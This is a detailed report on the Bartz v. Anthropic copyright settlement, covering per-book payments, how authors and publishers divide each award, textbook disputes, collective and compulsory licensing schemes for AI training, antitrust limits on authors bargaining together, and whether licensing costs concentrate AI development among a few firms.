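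Owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3 per cent, compared with a typical claim rate of about 10 per cent in class actions. A book counts as claimed if any one of its owners files, and a publisher can file for thousands of books at once, so this doesn't mean that 91 per cent of authors filed.

The search for authors is better evidence of how many a publisher could reach. The settlement administrator, JND, used records from more than 170 publishers, the Authors Guild and other sources. Excluding notices returned undelivered, it notified 506,194 people and companies connected with 99.5 per cent of the listed books. JND estimates that the whole job, including handling the claims, will cost about $15 million, or $31 a book. That is close to the $40 a title assumed in the Taylor & Francis example. It suggests that a publisher could afford to trace authors across a large backlist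 at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, but not at Johns Hopkins's price of under $100.

### From $3,000 a book to $2,203.56

Every claimed book receives the same amount, whatever its length or sales. The early estimate of "about $3,000" was roughly the whole fund divided by the number of listed books. Legal fees and costs have since reduced that figure, and unclaimed books have raised it because their share goes to the claimed ones.

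| | Per book |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion among all 482,460 listed books | $3,109 |
| After $122.5 million in fees and costs | $2,855 |
| The same money among the 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 |
| 70 per cent of that | $2,189 |
| First payment | $2,203.56 |

The first payment is about 70 per cent of the total because Anthropic is paying in instalments, and the three due by September 2026 were worth $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion. The extra $14 or so is probably interest. On that basis the full award will be about $3,150 a book. The headline figure was therefore accurate, but it is the award for each book, not the author's share.

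The payment per book depended on how many books were claimed and how much the lawyers received. Eleven days before the deadline, owners had claimed only 264,809 books, and the expected payment was around $4,876 a book, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Later claims reduced this to $2,931, assuming the lawyers received the $187.5 million they had requested. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, which added about $195 a book.

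Under the settlement, the last $450 million was due in September 2027, or earlier if Anthropic reached certain funding milestones. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that Anthropic's IPO in November made the money due within 30 days. Owners should therefore receive the rest soon after December.

It is less certain that the first payments have arrived. They were originally expected in August, but several parties appealed that month, including law firms that wanted a share of the fees. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) records that on 23 October lawyers for both sides told the court to expect payments in the week of 23 November. On 27 November the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website still described them as expected.

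The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, on a technology news site, that authors were being paid. According to the article, the first round covered nearly 450,000 books. That is more than owners had claimed in total, even though the administrator was withholding payment for every disputed book. The payments probably did begin on schedule, but the article is thin evidence, and no official count of the books paid for has appeared.

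### How authors and publishers divide each award

Authors and publishers are separate claimants. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) told authors to file for themselves because publishers could not file for them. If only the publisher filed and named the author, the administrator can still send the author a share. If the administrator can't reach the author, the author forfeits the money.

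For trade and university press books, the claim form offered a default split of half to the authors and half to the publisher. Co-authors divide their half equally unless they have agreed otherwise. Claimants didn't have to produce a contract if they all chose the default, but anyone who wanted a different split had to support it with documents.

Books from educational publishers have no default split, because their contracts vary too much. The author and the publisher each state in good faith the percentage they believe they are entitled to. An author who is the sole owner, because the book is self-published or the rights have reverted, receives the whole award. A publisher receives the whole award if the book is a work made for hire or if the publisher owes the author no royalties.

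Claimants who disagreed had 60 days to settle the matter themselves, twice what the court first allowed. The administrator then tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, the case goes to Theodore Cheng, the special master, a neutral decision-maker the court appointed. Nobody can appeal his decisions. The contracts and arguments both sides send him stay sealed, so other authors may learn little from them about how to read their own contracts.

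The three invented examples below use the likely full award of $3,150.

If a novelist's book is still in print and both author and publisher chose the default split, each receives $1,575, including $1,101.78 in the first payment. The administrator pays the author directly, so an unearned advance doesn't reduce the author's share. At HarperCollins, the same author would have received $2,500 for a three-year licence.

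Another novelist recovered the rights to an out-of-print book in 2019 and receives the full $3,150. If the rights had reverted in 2023, the publisher would probably be entitled to half, or $1,575. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) gives the cutoff as 10 August 2022, the later of Anthropic's two download dates, because a publisher that still held the rights then was one of the owners whose rights Anthropic infringed.

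Two professors wrote a textbook for a joint royalty of 10 per cent, and the publisher claims 90 per cent of the award. Each professor gets $157.50 if that claim succeeds, or $787.50 if they persuade the publisher or Cheng that the two sides should split the award evenly. Neither side receives anything until the split is settled.

### Textbook authors and the 90 per cent claims

Disputes over textbooks are the hardest to settle, because the contracts seldom say how to share money from an infringement case. Many educational publishers have instead used the royalty rate, so an author on a 10 per cent royalty would get 10 per cent of the settlement money and the publisher 90 per cent. Authors told Writer Beware that Wiley and Pearson were claiming between 75 and 90 per cent. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the TAA, which represents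 about 4,000 textbook and academic authors, wrote to the court in October that publishers were in many cases claiming 85 to 95 per cent. The academic publisher Sage sent authors a letter telling them to claim 10 per cent, and later corrected it.

The publishers' reading has some logic, because the settlement pays for copies that Anthropic should have bought, and the author would have earned 10 per cent on each. But $3,150 is many times the price of a textbook, so most of the award does not replace a lost sale. Publishers keep 90 per cent of ordinary sales partly because they pay to print, promote and sell the book, and they did none of this to earn the award. The publishers' reasoning would also leave novelists with 10 or 15 per cent, yet trade publishers accepted half.

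The TAA estimates that educational authors make up roughly a quarter of the class. If a quarter of the claimed books are educational, the difference between an even split and a 90/10 split is about $139 million. Each author's share of that is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The two professors together have about $1,260 at stake, while a publisher with 1,000 such books has $1.26 million at stake and can prepare one argument for all of them. The TAA's director, Kim Pawlak, told the court that authors often had no copy of an old contract, no contact at the publisher and no idea how to argue for a percentage.

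### Mistaken claims

Many other disputes began with errors. When authors first saw their co-claimants' figures in September, some found that a publisher had claimed all the money for a book still in print, or a share for a book whose rights had reverted to the author years earlier. One author found claims on 16 reverted books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) listed dozens of publishers that authors had reported, including the five largest US trade houses.

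Writer Beware suspected poor records or a flaw in the claims system more than greed, and the publishers' replies mostly support that view. Kensington's chief executive, Steve Zacharius, blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form and promised authors their half. HarperCollins corrected its claims on reverted books. Titan Books said it had tried to remove reverted titles and asked authors to point out any it had missed.

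Literary agencies also appeared as claimants, usually for 15 per cent or more, but several agencies told their clients they had not filed claims. One agent thought publishers had copied the agency's details from the payment clause in publishing contracts, as if the award were licence income. Agents own no rights in the books, so the Guild says any commission is a matter between agents and their authors.

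Even honest errors took authors time to correct and delayed payment, because the administrator would not pay claims on a disputed book. In November, Writer Beware reported that corrections sometimes seemed to vanish from the claims website, apparently because staff had to review each one by hand.

### Out-of-print and unregistered books

On 18 September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) called on publishers to give up their claims on long out-of-print books and to pay authors for works the publishers had failed to register. The TAA and other writers' organisations joined the demand.

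Rights in an out-of-print book often revert only when the author asks for them. A publisher may therefore still own the rights to a book it stopped selling long ago, and can claim $1,575 for it. The Guild asked publishers to withdraw claims on books without a sale in more than ten years, but this relied on their goodwill, since the settlement rules entitle a publisher that held the rights in August 2022 to its share. The Guild also advised authors who had never requested reversion that they might be able to claim the full amount if royalty statements had stopped coming.

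The demand over unregistered books has a stronger legal basis. Some contracts require the publisher to register the copyright, and the Authors Guild thinks an author may be able to sue for breach if the publisher did not. The Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers' Failure to Register Authors' Copyrights* (2026) followed complaints that began after the settlement. Writer Beware quotes an author whose publisher registered two books but not the other three. At $1,575 a book, the author and the publisher each collect $3,150 for the registered books, and the author loses $4,725 on the others.

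Macmillan has offered to compensate authors who lost awards because it had not registered their books, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The Guild urges other publishers to do the same. It also reports that some publishers are willing to be flexible when an author has no reversion paperwork.

### The publishers' case for half

Publishers argue that they are victims of the piracy too. The Association of American Publishers supported the settlement, and its president, Maria Pallante, filed a declaration in favour of the plan for dividing the money. *Anthropic Settlement*, the University of California Press's guidance for its authors, says the press will claim on all its eligible books. Many publishing contracts split infringement awards equally, and the settlement's default split does the same. Publishers can also argue that their registrations made many books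 eligible and that their records helped JND find the authors.

Authors' groups also accepted the default. The Authors Guild, Novelists, Inc., Romance Writers of America and two others called the plan "fair, reasonable, and adequate" in a joint declaration quoted in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). They valued a simple process that let authors file on their own.

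Individual authors were angrier, especially when they saw the totals. Bloomsbury announced that the settlement covered 14,087 of its titles. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculated that, at $1,500 per title, the publisher would receive $21 million. Bloomsbury's authors would together receive the same amount, divided among thousands of people.

A publisher can also decline its half so that the author receives the full award. She Writes Press and its sister imprint SparkPress did this by not claiming on their 222 eligible books, giving up about $350,000. Their authors generally pay towards the cost of publication, so publishers that pay advances may be less likely to do the same.

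### Whether half has become the norm

The settlement has not visibly changed how AI licence fees are split between authors and publishers. HarperCollins and Black Inc. had offered authors half before Anthropic settled, and no deal made public since is known to have taken its split from the settlement. Cambridge is not known to have raised its authors' 20 per cent since then, so a Cambridge author could receive half of the Anthropic payment and a fifth of a licence fee for the same book.

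The reasons for the even split do not carry over easily to training licences either. The split comes from clauses about suing infringers, where author and publisher have both been wronged and may share the cost of the case. In a training licence they are selling something, and they first have to settle who owns it. The Guild supported an even split of the settlement but months later recommended 80 to 90 per cent for authors in training licences, so it clearly does not regard the settlement as a precedent for licensing.

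An even split could still become the figure people cite in later negotiations, though this is conjecture. Publishers could use it when trade authors ask for 80 per cent, and academic authors could use it when publishers offer 20. But the settlement's default applies only to this fund, unlike the 25 per cent e-book royalty, and publishers' contract terms will matter more.

### What the sum did to licence prices

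There is no direct evidence that the settlement affected licensing prices. The best-known prices per title, HarperCollins's $5,000 and Johns Hopkins's estimate of under $100, both predate it. Neither Wiley nor Taylor & Francis publishes a price per book.

The $3,150 is also a poor measure of what a book is worth for training, because it reflects the risk Anthropic faced at trial. A trial might have cost Anthropic nothing, or anything from $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a book to $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. A developer that buys its books lawfully does not face that risk in the same form.

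The settlement could still have changed what developers expect to pay if they lose. In the bargaining model used earlier, a developer saw a 10 per cent chance of having to pay $5,000 for scanning and training on a book, and the licence price came to $400. If developers now expect to pay $3,000 instead, their expected loss falls from $500 to $300 and the price falls to $300. If the settlement also leads them to put the chance of losing at 20 per cent, their expected loss rises to $600 and the price to $450. The settlement could therefore raise or lower the price, depending on what developers believed before.

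Anthropic is paying about $3,150 for each pirated book on the list, roughly a hundred times what it seems to have spent on buying and scanning a book. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid pirate libraries, but they can do so by scanning second-hand books.

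## Collective licences and marketplaces for authors' works

An author who negotiates alone has little leverage, because a developer can usually train on another book instead. Authors' organisations have therefore looked for ways to license many books together, or to let authors license their work without waiting for their publishers. In Britain, the bodies that collect photocopying fees have developed a collective licence for AI. In the United States, the Authors Guild backs Created by Humans, an online marketplace. The French newspaper Le Monde shares AI income with its journalists under an agreement with their unions. An Indian government committee has proposed a compulsory licence, under which authors would receive payment but could not refuse the use of their work.

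| | British licence | Created by Humans | Le Monde | Indian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Publishers; authors' role unclear | Each author | The newspaper | Nobody |
| Who sets the price | Licensing agency and buyer | Author, from a suggested range | Newspaper and buyer | Government-appointed committee |
| Who shares the money | Split not public | Author, after platform's fee and any agent's or publisher's share | Journalists get 25% | Collecting societies pass it on |
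| Known AI buyers | None | None | OpenAI, Perplexity | Proposal only |

### The British licence

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) lets businesses, schools and public bodies copy from books and journals for a fee, without tracing the owner of each page. It is a non-profit owned by four member bodies, including the ALCS for authors and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) for publishers. In April 2025 the ALCS and PLS agreed that the CLA should develop a generative AI licence, mainly for rightsholders who could not negotiate their own deals, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025).

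The Copyright Licensing Agency's *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence* promised the licence for the third quarter of 2025, but that December the agency's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told peers that it would come "in the next year" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Publishers could start opting in from March 2026, when the CLA was in early discussions with AI companies (Tobitt, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, 2026). The agency now advertises the licence to developers and offers to cover them against infringement claims, but it has not named a customer. In the autumn, Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still described what collective licensing "could" do for publishers.

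Publishers choose which works to include and which uses to allow, from training, fine-tuning and retrieval, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. It is much less clear what authors can choose. The CLA has not explained publicly how an author who kept the training right could hold back a book that the publisher had opted in. Wiggin reports that the revenue will go back to publishers, while Dederding told peers that the CLA's income also reaches authors, through the ALCS. Authors will probably get a share, since the ALCS helped to design the scheme, but the CLA is not known to have published the split.

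The agency tailors its terms to each buyer and publishes no price. Suppose it sold a licence to 40,000 books for £2 million and kept 10 per cent for its costs. Each book would earn £45, and an author on an equal split would get £22.50. That is less than the figure of about $50 in the Cambridge example, though the author would have done almost no work for it.

British writers trust the ALCS much more than they trust publishers. In its 2024 survey, 81 per cent said they would trust it with an AI licence and 4 per cent said they would trust their publisher, according to Holloway, in *Report Finds Half of Writers Support AI Licensing Deals*. The gap is probably smaller among writers in general, because the respondents were already members and received money through the ALCS. Publishers Weekly reports that 72 per cent wanted to keep a right to opt out, but few might use it. Ed Newton-Rex, who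 runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators, told the peers that when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10 per cent of eligible people opted out. He put this down to missed emails and confusion.

Finding buyers is the harder problem. Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, told Tobitt that developers would want the licence because websites are blocking their software, lawsuits are multiplying and the web is filling with poor text. Blocking matters more for magazines than for books, since a developer can still buy a book and scan it. PLS says demand is strongest for news, academic journals, medical literature, reference works and local-language material, a list that does not include novels or general nonfiction.

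Visual artists have already had this difficulty. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the peers that it had approached almost every company that makes image generators. Many replied that they would wait for the government's decision on copyright, and none had paid for its collection of about 200,000 images. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the Lords committee urged ministers to rule out the opt-out exception for AI training, which Cambridge had also opposed. The government dropped the plan that month. Developers now have one less reason to wait, but the text licence still has no publicly known customer.

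Businesses that use AI may be more likely to buy licences than the companies that build the largest models. Dederding saw real interest from firms that want to train small models for their own purposes and worry about compliance. The US experience is similar. Publishers Weekly's *How Copyright Clearance Center’s Michael Healy Advocates for Responsible AI* (2024) describes how the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), the CLA's US counterpart, added AI uses to the annual licence that companies already buy. CCC later announced, in *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing*, a separate licence for training models that outsiders will use. The expanded annual licence had a ready market among existing customers, but for the training licence CCC, like the CLA, has to persuade developers who may think they need no licence.

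### Created by Humans

The marketplace Created by Humans opened to the public in January 2025. Authors list their books and choose which AI uses to allow. They can review the terms of a proposed deal before agreeing, and they can still license the same books elsewhere. This comes much closer to the "specific" consent that the Society of Authors wants than a form covering every future licence does.

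The Authors Guild reports that licensing platforms use statistical models to recommend a price range, sometimes based on how often users' prompts draw on a book. The author can accept or reject the price. The platform deducts a small fee, and the agent and publisher may also be owed a share.

The site had made no deals when it launched, according to NPR's *Major authors hope new AI licensing site will help them keep control*, though its co-founder, Trip Adler, said it was talking to AI companies. Susan Orlean, one of the well-known writers who supported the site, called its protections at that stage "conceptual rather than actual". The company is not known to have announced a sale since then, but some may have taken place, because developers often insist on secrecy.

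Asking each author about each deal makes the collection harder to sell. In a Guild survey that NPR cites, a third of authors were willing to license their work. If a third of 1,200 authors listed one book each and half of those accepted an offer, the developer would get 200 books instead of 1,200.

The marketplace only partly frees authors from their publishers. Authors who self-publish or whose rights have reverted can sell licences on their own. Licensing a book still in print may also require the publisher's signature, so the Guild wants platforms to let publishers join. Newton-Rex named several competing marketplaces to the peers and saw no shortage of material for sale. In his view, AI companies are unwilling to pay for it.

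### Le Monde's journalists

Le Monde licensed its journalism to OpenAI in March 2024 and later to the AI search company Perplexity. Under an agreement with its unions, it gives journalists 25 per cent of the income from these deals. The newspaper decides whether to sell and at what price. The journalists consent collectively to how the income is shared, so a reporter who dislikes OpenAI cannot withdraw an article.

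The unions could build on a 2019 French law that gives press publishers a "neighbouring right", separate from copyright, to payment when online services reuse their articles. The law also entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share of that payment, which employers and unions set by collective agreement. If they cannot agree, a commission can set it. Few book authors have anything comparable. Cambridge, for example, chose the 20 per cent that authors receive on its terms.

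How much the journalists receive depends on the sum to which the 25 per cent applies. When Le Monde announced the OpenAI deal, it said the fee included an amount for neighbouring rights and promised the newsroom a share of that amount. If the 25 per cent applies only to that part, the journalists get less than a quarter of the whole fee. In an invented example, a deal brings in €4 million a year and the newspaper has 500 journalists. A quarter of the whole fee would give each of them €2,000 a year. If neighbouring rights made up half of the fee, each would get €1,000.

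French law also presumes that freelance press journalists are employees, which helps them share in such agreements. US law treats most freelancers, and nearly all book authors, as independent businesses.

### Why US authors can't bargain as a union

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, even if the price is reasonable. Employees have an exemption that allows them to strike, but book authors are not employees. If 5,000 novelists agreed to reject any training licence below $5,000, a developer could sue them for three times its losses.

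In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), the Second Circuit considered a similar arrangement, in which members of the Dramatists Guild licensed their plays only on the Guild's minimum terms. A producer sued, and the court held that the labour exemption did not protect the playwrights because they were not employees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The Court accepted that the fees were low but still treated the boycott as price-fixing.

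In 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston applied the labour exemption from antitrust law to jockeys who had refused to race, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labour. Authors could try the same argument, but a training licence for a finished book looks more like a sale of property than pay for work.

Most screenwriters are employees, so they could strike in 2023 and win limits on how studios use AI, although the studios usually own the scripts. Novelists own their copyrights but cannot strike together.

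Authors can still lobby and sue together, and the Guild can publish model clauses and recommended splits if each member decides alone whether to follow them. An agreement among members to refuse any split below 80 per cent would be far riskier. The Anthropic settlement is probably the closest US authors have come to selling as a group, but it left each of them to negotiate future licences separately.

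### How collecting societies stay within the law

A collecting society also sells competing authors' works at a single price. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the television network CBS argued that BMI and ASCAP, which license music for broadcast, were fixing prices. The Supreme Court refused to treat their blanket licences as automatically illegal. It reasoned that a broadcaster could not practically negotiate with thousands of composers, so a licence to the whole catalogue was in effect a new product that no composer could have sold alone. On remand, an appeals court upheld the licences because CBS could still license music directly from composers.

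The two societies also operate under court orders that date from 1941. ASCAP must license any broadcaster that asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. A songwriter who joins ASCAP therefore cannot use it to keep a song off a particular station.

An AI licence has the best chance of passing this test if authors remain free to sell separately. CCC's training licence is voluntary and non-exclusive, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A marketplace where each author sets a price is even safer, although suggested prices carry some risk. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage over software that recommended rents to competing landlords, based partly on their private data. A marketplace that suggested a rough price range to authors without using their confidential deals would be easier to defend.

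These conditions limit how far a collective licence can raise the price. Antitrust law allows joint selling that saves a developer the cost of finding and paying thousands of people, which makes small licences worth selling. But a developer that dislikes the society's price can approach authors one by one, and the law forbids the joint refusal that would give them real leverage.

British collecting societies work under lighter rules. The Intellectual Property Office regulates them, and a specialist tribunal can settle disputes over their licence terms. Dederding told the peers that the CLA's collective licences had existed alongside publishers' own deals for 40 years.

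### Compulsory licensing

In December 2025 a committee formed by India's commerce ministry proposed removing copyright owners' right to refuse AI training. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access. Once they earned money from a model, they would pay a percentage of its revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. A central body would collect the money and pass it to a collecting society for each type of work. Owners who had not joined a society could register their works and claim a share.

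If a developer earned $10 billion and the rate was 1 per cent, it would pay $100 million. If half of that went to books and owners had registered a million of them, each book would earn an average of $50, which the author might have to share with a publisher. The society would need a rule for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by length, because nobody can reliably measure what one book contributed to a model.

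The strongest argument for the scheme is that developers could not avoid payment by scanning second-hand books. In the earlier bargaining model, once courts had accepted scanning as fair use, no price for training alone suited both sides, and the author got nothing. Under a compulsory licence, that author would get $50. Authors with obscure books would benefit most, because developers are unlikely to approach them directly. Developers would also not have to trace millions of owners. The technology industry body Nasscom dissented from the proposal, preferring an exception that would let developers train without paying unless owners had reserved their rights.

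A compulsory licence would pay authors but take away their power to refuse, which many of them value as much as the money. The British survey found almost equal support for permission and for payment. The licence would also hold down what authors could earn from voluntary deals. A developer that can train on a book for $50 has no reason to pay $5,000 for the same right, so it would pay more only for something extra, such as a clean file or permission to quote.

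The rate could also fall out of date. In 1909 Congress created a compulsory licence for recordings of songs, at two cents a copy. The rate did not change until 1978, while US consumer prices rose about sevenfold. Payments set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the industry, but authors would still have to lobby a government committee against some of the world's richest companies.

Whether authors gain from the scheme depends largely on what courts would decide without it. If training needs permission, a compulsory licence replaces a valuable right with a set fee, but if training is free, the fee is income authors would not otherwise get. Training may now be free in India. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, summarises the result of the news agency ANI's Indian suit against OpenAI as a finding that training is fair dealing, the local counterpart of fair use. If that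 stands, Indian authors need a new law to be paid at all.

The US Copyright Office thought in May 2025 that government intervention would be premature while voluntary licensing was developing. The Guild opposes authors giving up control of their works. It supports licensing partly because it believes that if AI companies needed licences instead of relying on fair use, authors could refuse to grant them.

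### Disagreement among authors

Authors disagree about whether to license even when they have the choice. In the ALCS survey, half supported licensing deals, but more than 80 per cent wanted to be included if the society secured one. Holloway suspects that the difference is partly writers who would prefer no licence but are being pragmatic. Wiggin's *AI Licences* cites a Society of Authors poll in which 97 per cent of members polled did not consent to AI developers using their work. Because the question described use without permission, credit or payment, even authors eager to sell would have answered no.

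The Guild argues that waiting to offer licences is dangerous. It compares AI with the arrival of the file-sharing service Napster, when record companies delayed selling music online and many listeners got used to taking it free. The industry later moved them to licensed services but never recovered the old prices. The comparison supports offering licences early, though the record companies also had to win in court before people would pay. Opponents of licensing answer that a fee doesn't undo the harm of a model that competes with authors.

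These differences became public in a dispute over a voluntary code, the Ethical AI Charter, which the Society of Authors launched on 14 October 2026 for organisations that use generative AI. Davis (2026) described it as a "small step" in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*. The other signatories included the Australian Society of Authors, the Writers' Union of Canada and the publisher Alma Books. The charter was not a licence and did not sell anybody's rights.

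In the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), signatories promised to assess the risks of each AI use, publish a policy on it, and ask creators before training a generative model on their work. They also promised to favour AI services from developers who license their training data, "where viable alternatives exist". If enough publishers had kept that promise, there would have been a small market for licensed models. But the charter had no inspections or penalties, and signatories judged for themselves which alternatives were viable.

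Many members were furious. In *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, the novelist Charles objected that the authors' bodies had apparently signed without consulting the people they represent. Charles also thought that publishers cutting jobs could use the charter as an "ethical" badge without changing anything. The charter did require some action, since signatories had to publish a policy. The complaint about consultation is harder to answer, because these organisations ask publishers not to agree to things on authors' behalf.

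Charles was answering a defence of the charter that the Society's chief executive had published on 15 October, the day after the launch. Ganley (2026), in *CEO Blog*, insisted that the Society still opposed generative AI and that no use of it could be truly ethical, given how developers had trained their models. The aim of making publishers disclose AI use they were keeping quiet about was reasonable, but it was hard to reconcile with the word "ethical" in the charter's title.

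On 21 October the Society of Authors withdrew from the charter to give itself time to listen to members (Davis, 2026, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*). It scheduled a discussion for its annual meeting on 19 November. Its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) asked members whether a pledge on AI use had any value in principle and what changes they wanted, and suggested dropping "ethical" from the charter's title.

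## Does licensing leave AI development to fewer firms?

The charter that the Society of Authors withdrew from asked its signatories to favour AI services from developers who license their training data. If only the largest developers can afford licences, that preference would help them against smaller rivals and leave authors with fewer buyers for their work. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, makes the fullest case that this will happen.

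In Peukert's account, a developer needs licensed text to build a competitive model. Negotiating and paying for that text is a large fixed cost, which a big company can spread over more users. Content owners may sell exclusively to one developer or give their biggest customers the best terms. A developer that cannot buy licensed text has to train on older, narrower or more repetitive text, so its models fall behind and it may have to leave the market. Peukert expects content owners to consolidate too, because only the largest can negotiate directly with AI companies. His examples come mainly from news and online platforms, and parts of the argument are weaker for books.

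### Whether a developer needs licensed books

A new developer can buy and scan books as Anthropic did. If other courts follow Judge Alsup's ruling, the developer would need licences only for what a scan cannot provide, such as permission to quote.

Books are also a small part of a model's training data. At 100,000 tokens each, the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement contain about 48 billion tokens, less than 0.3 per cent of the 18 trillion in the largest training sets Microsoft cites. The law professor Matthew Sag calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to publish as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3. He concludes that deals with large content owners can never replace the open web. If he is right, a new developer's prospects depend much more on whether it is allowed to copy websites than on whether it can afford books.

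Licensed text could still matter to developers even if it makes up little of their training data. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), notes that developers generally train on large amounts of public data and then fine-tune on smaller, proprietary sets. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) found signs that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on paywalled technical books, and infers that such text is important to developers. Its evidence does not show how much worse GPT-4o would have been without those books.

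### The price of half a million books

At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, the settlement's 482,460 books would cost about $2.4 billion to license for three years, or $804 million a year. To cover the fee, a developer with 400 million users would need about $2 a year from each, while one with a million users would need $804.

Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, so the books would cost about 3 per cent of that. They look more expensive compared with training a single model. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Both models date from 2023, and training costs have risen steeply since. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which draws on the index, concluded that only a few companies could afford to train at such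 prices, even without licence fees.

The table compares four prices for the same books. The start-up is invented and has raised $50 million in total.

| Price per title | All 482,460 books | Share of Meta's 2025 capital spending | Share of the start-up's funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (HarperCollins) | $2.4 billion | 3.3% | 48 times |
| $375 (rough estimate for Taylor & Francis) | $181 million | 0.25% | 3.6 times |
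| $30 (buying and scanning) | $14.5 million | 0.02% | 29% |
| $0.75 (the AAUP's guess of a thousandth of a penny a word) | $362,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.7% |

Meta could pay any of these prices, but the start-up could pay only the lowest without strain. The concentration argument therefore depends heavily on a price that is not yet settled. HarperCollins's $5,000 price was for a small, selected set of books, and no developer is known to have paid it for hundreds of thousands. The start-up could also license fewer books. If a model's gain from books rises with the square root of their number, as in the earlier example, a tenth of the collection would provide almost a third of the value.

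*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, collects both sides' claims about cost. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told the Office that any payment above a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That estimate covers payment for everything in a training set, not just books.

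Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, warned of a "worst of both worlds" in which a deal could cost too much for all but the largest companies and still pay each creator almost nothing. The arithmetic supports this. At $10 a book, the whole collection would cost $4.8 million, a tenth of the start-up's money, and an author who split the fee equally with the publisher would receive $5.

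The Office accepted that licensing will always be easier for companies with more money, but observed that licences might not be the largest cost for their smaller competitors, which also have to pay for computing. That is probably true of a company trying to match the leading models, but it is less convincing for one training a small model, because the computing may cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

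### Fees that grow with the developer

A fixed fee favours large developers because every developer pays the same amount. If access to all the settlement books instead cost 2 per cent of revenue, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay $400 million, and a start-up with $5 million would pay $100,000. Under the HarperCollins price, the fee would be 4 per cent of the large company's annual revenue and 160 times the start-up's.

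Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained told the Copyright Office that small companies were already sharing revenue with rightsholders without paying anything up front. The Office thought such terms could suit new developers. It also said that some academic research would probably be fair use and need no licence.

Authors have less reason to like this arrangement, because the start-up's $100,000 comes to 21 cents a book, and the bank transfer might cost more than the author's share. Sag notes that the music society ASCAP doesn't make direct deposits below $1. One argument for collective licences is that a collecting society could pool many small developers' fees before paying authors.

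Revenue is also a poor measure when a developer gives its model away. Meta has released models that other companies can download and run, and it told the Office that no company could afford licence fees based on how others use them. A fee based only on Meta's own income from such a model might be close to zero, even if others used it widely.

Unlike a training licence, a retrieval licence can charge by use. At 2 cents each time the system consults a book, a start-up with 500,000 consultations would pay $10,000, and a company with five billion would pay $100 million. Nobody has to estimate revenue, and the money goes to the books people use.

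### Exclusive deals

The law professor Kristelia García describes OpenAI's licences with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as exclusive, and argues that they give OpenAI a "data moat". The five-year News Corp deal, reportedly worth $250 million, is beyond a start-up's means. But Reddit also licensed its content to Google, as Sag points out, and the Associated Press announced a deal with Google in January 2025. Other agreements may be exclusive, but most of their terms are secret.

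The book deals with known terms, those of HarperCollins and Taylor & Francis, are non-exclusive, as the bargaining model used earlier would predict. Suppose three developers want a book and would pay at most $700, $500 and $300 for a non-exclusive licence. Each licence costs the author $100 in expected losses, and each negotiation splits the gain equally. The author collects $400, $300 and $200, or $900 in all.

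An exclusive licence would cost the first developer $700 instead of $400, because it would have to compensate the author for the two lost sales, which were worth $300 after the expected losses. The developer would pay the extra only if denying its rivals a licence was worth at least $300 to it. It would rarely be worth that much, because the rivals could scan the book or train on a different one. Exclusivity would be more attractive if courts required permission, or for specialist works with no close substitute.

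A publisher can also shut out small developers without promising anyone exclusivity. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Copyright Office that it would not make business sense even for large rightsholders to hire enough licensing agents to deal with thousands of small users. Suppose each side spends $20,000 on lawyers and staff to reach an agreement. A start-up that wants 100 books at $375 each would pay $37,500, less than the $40,000 the two sides would spend on reaching the agreement. Collective licences could solve this problem, but neither the British nor the US training licence has a publicly known AI customer.

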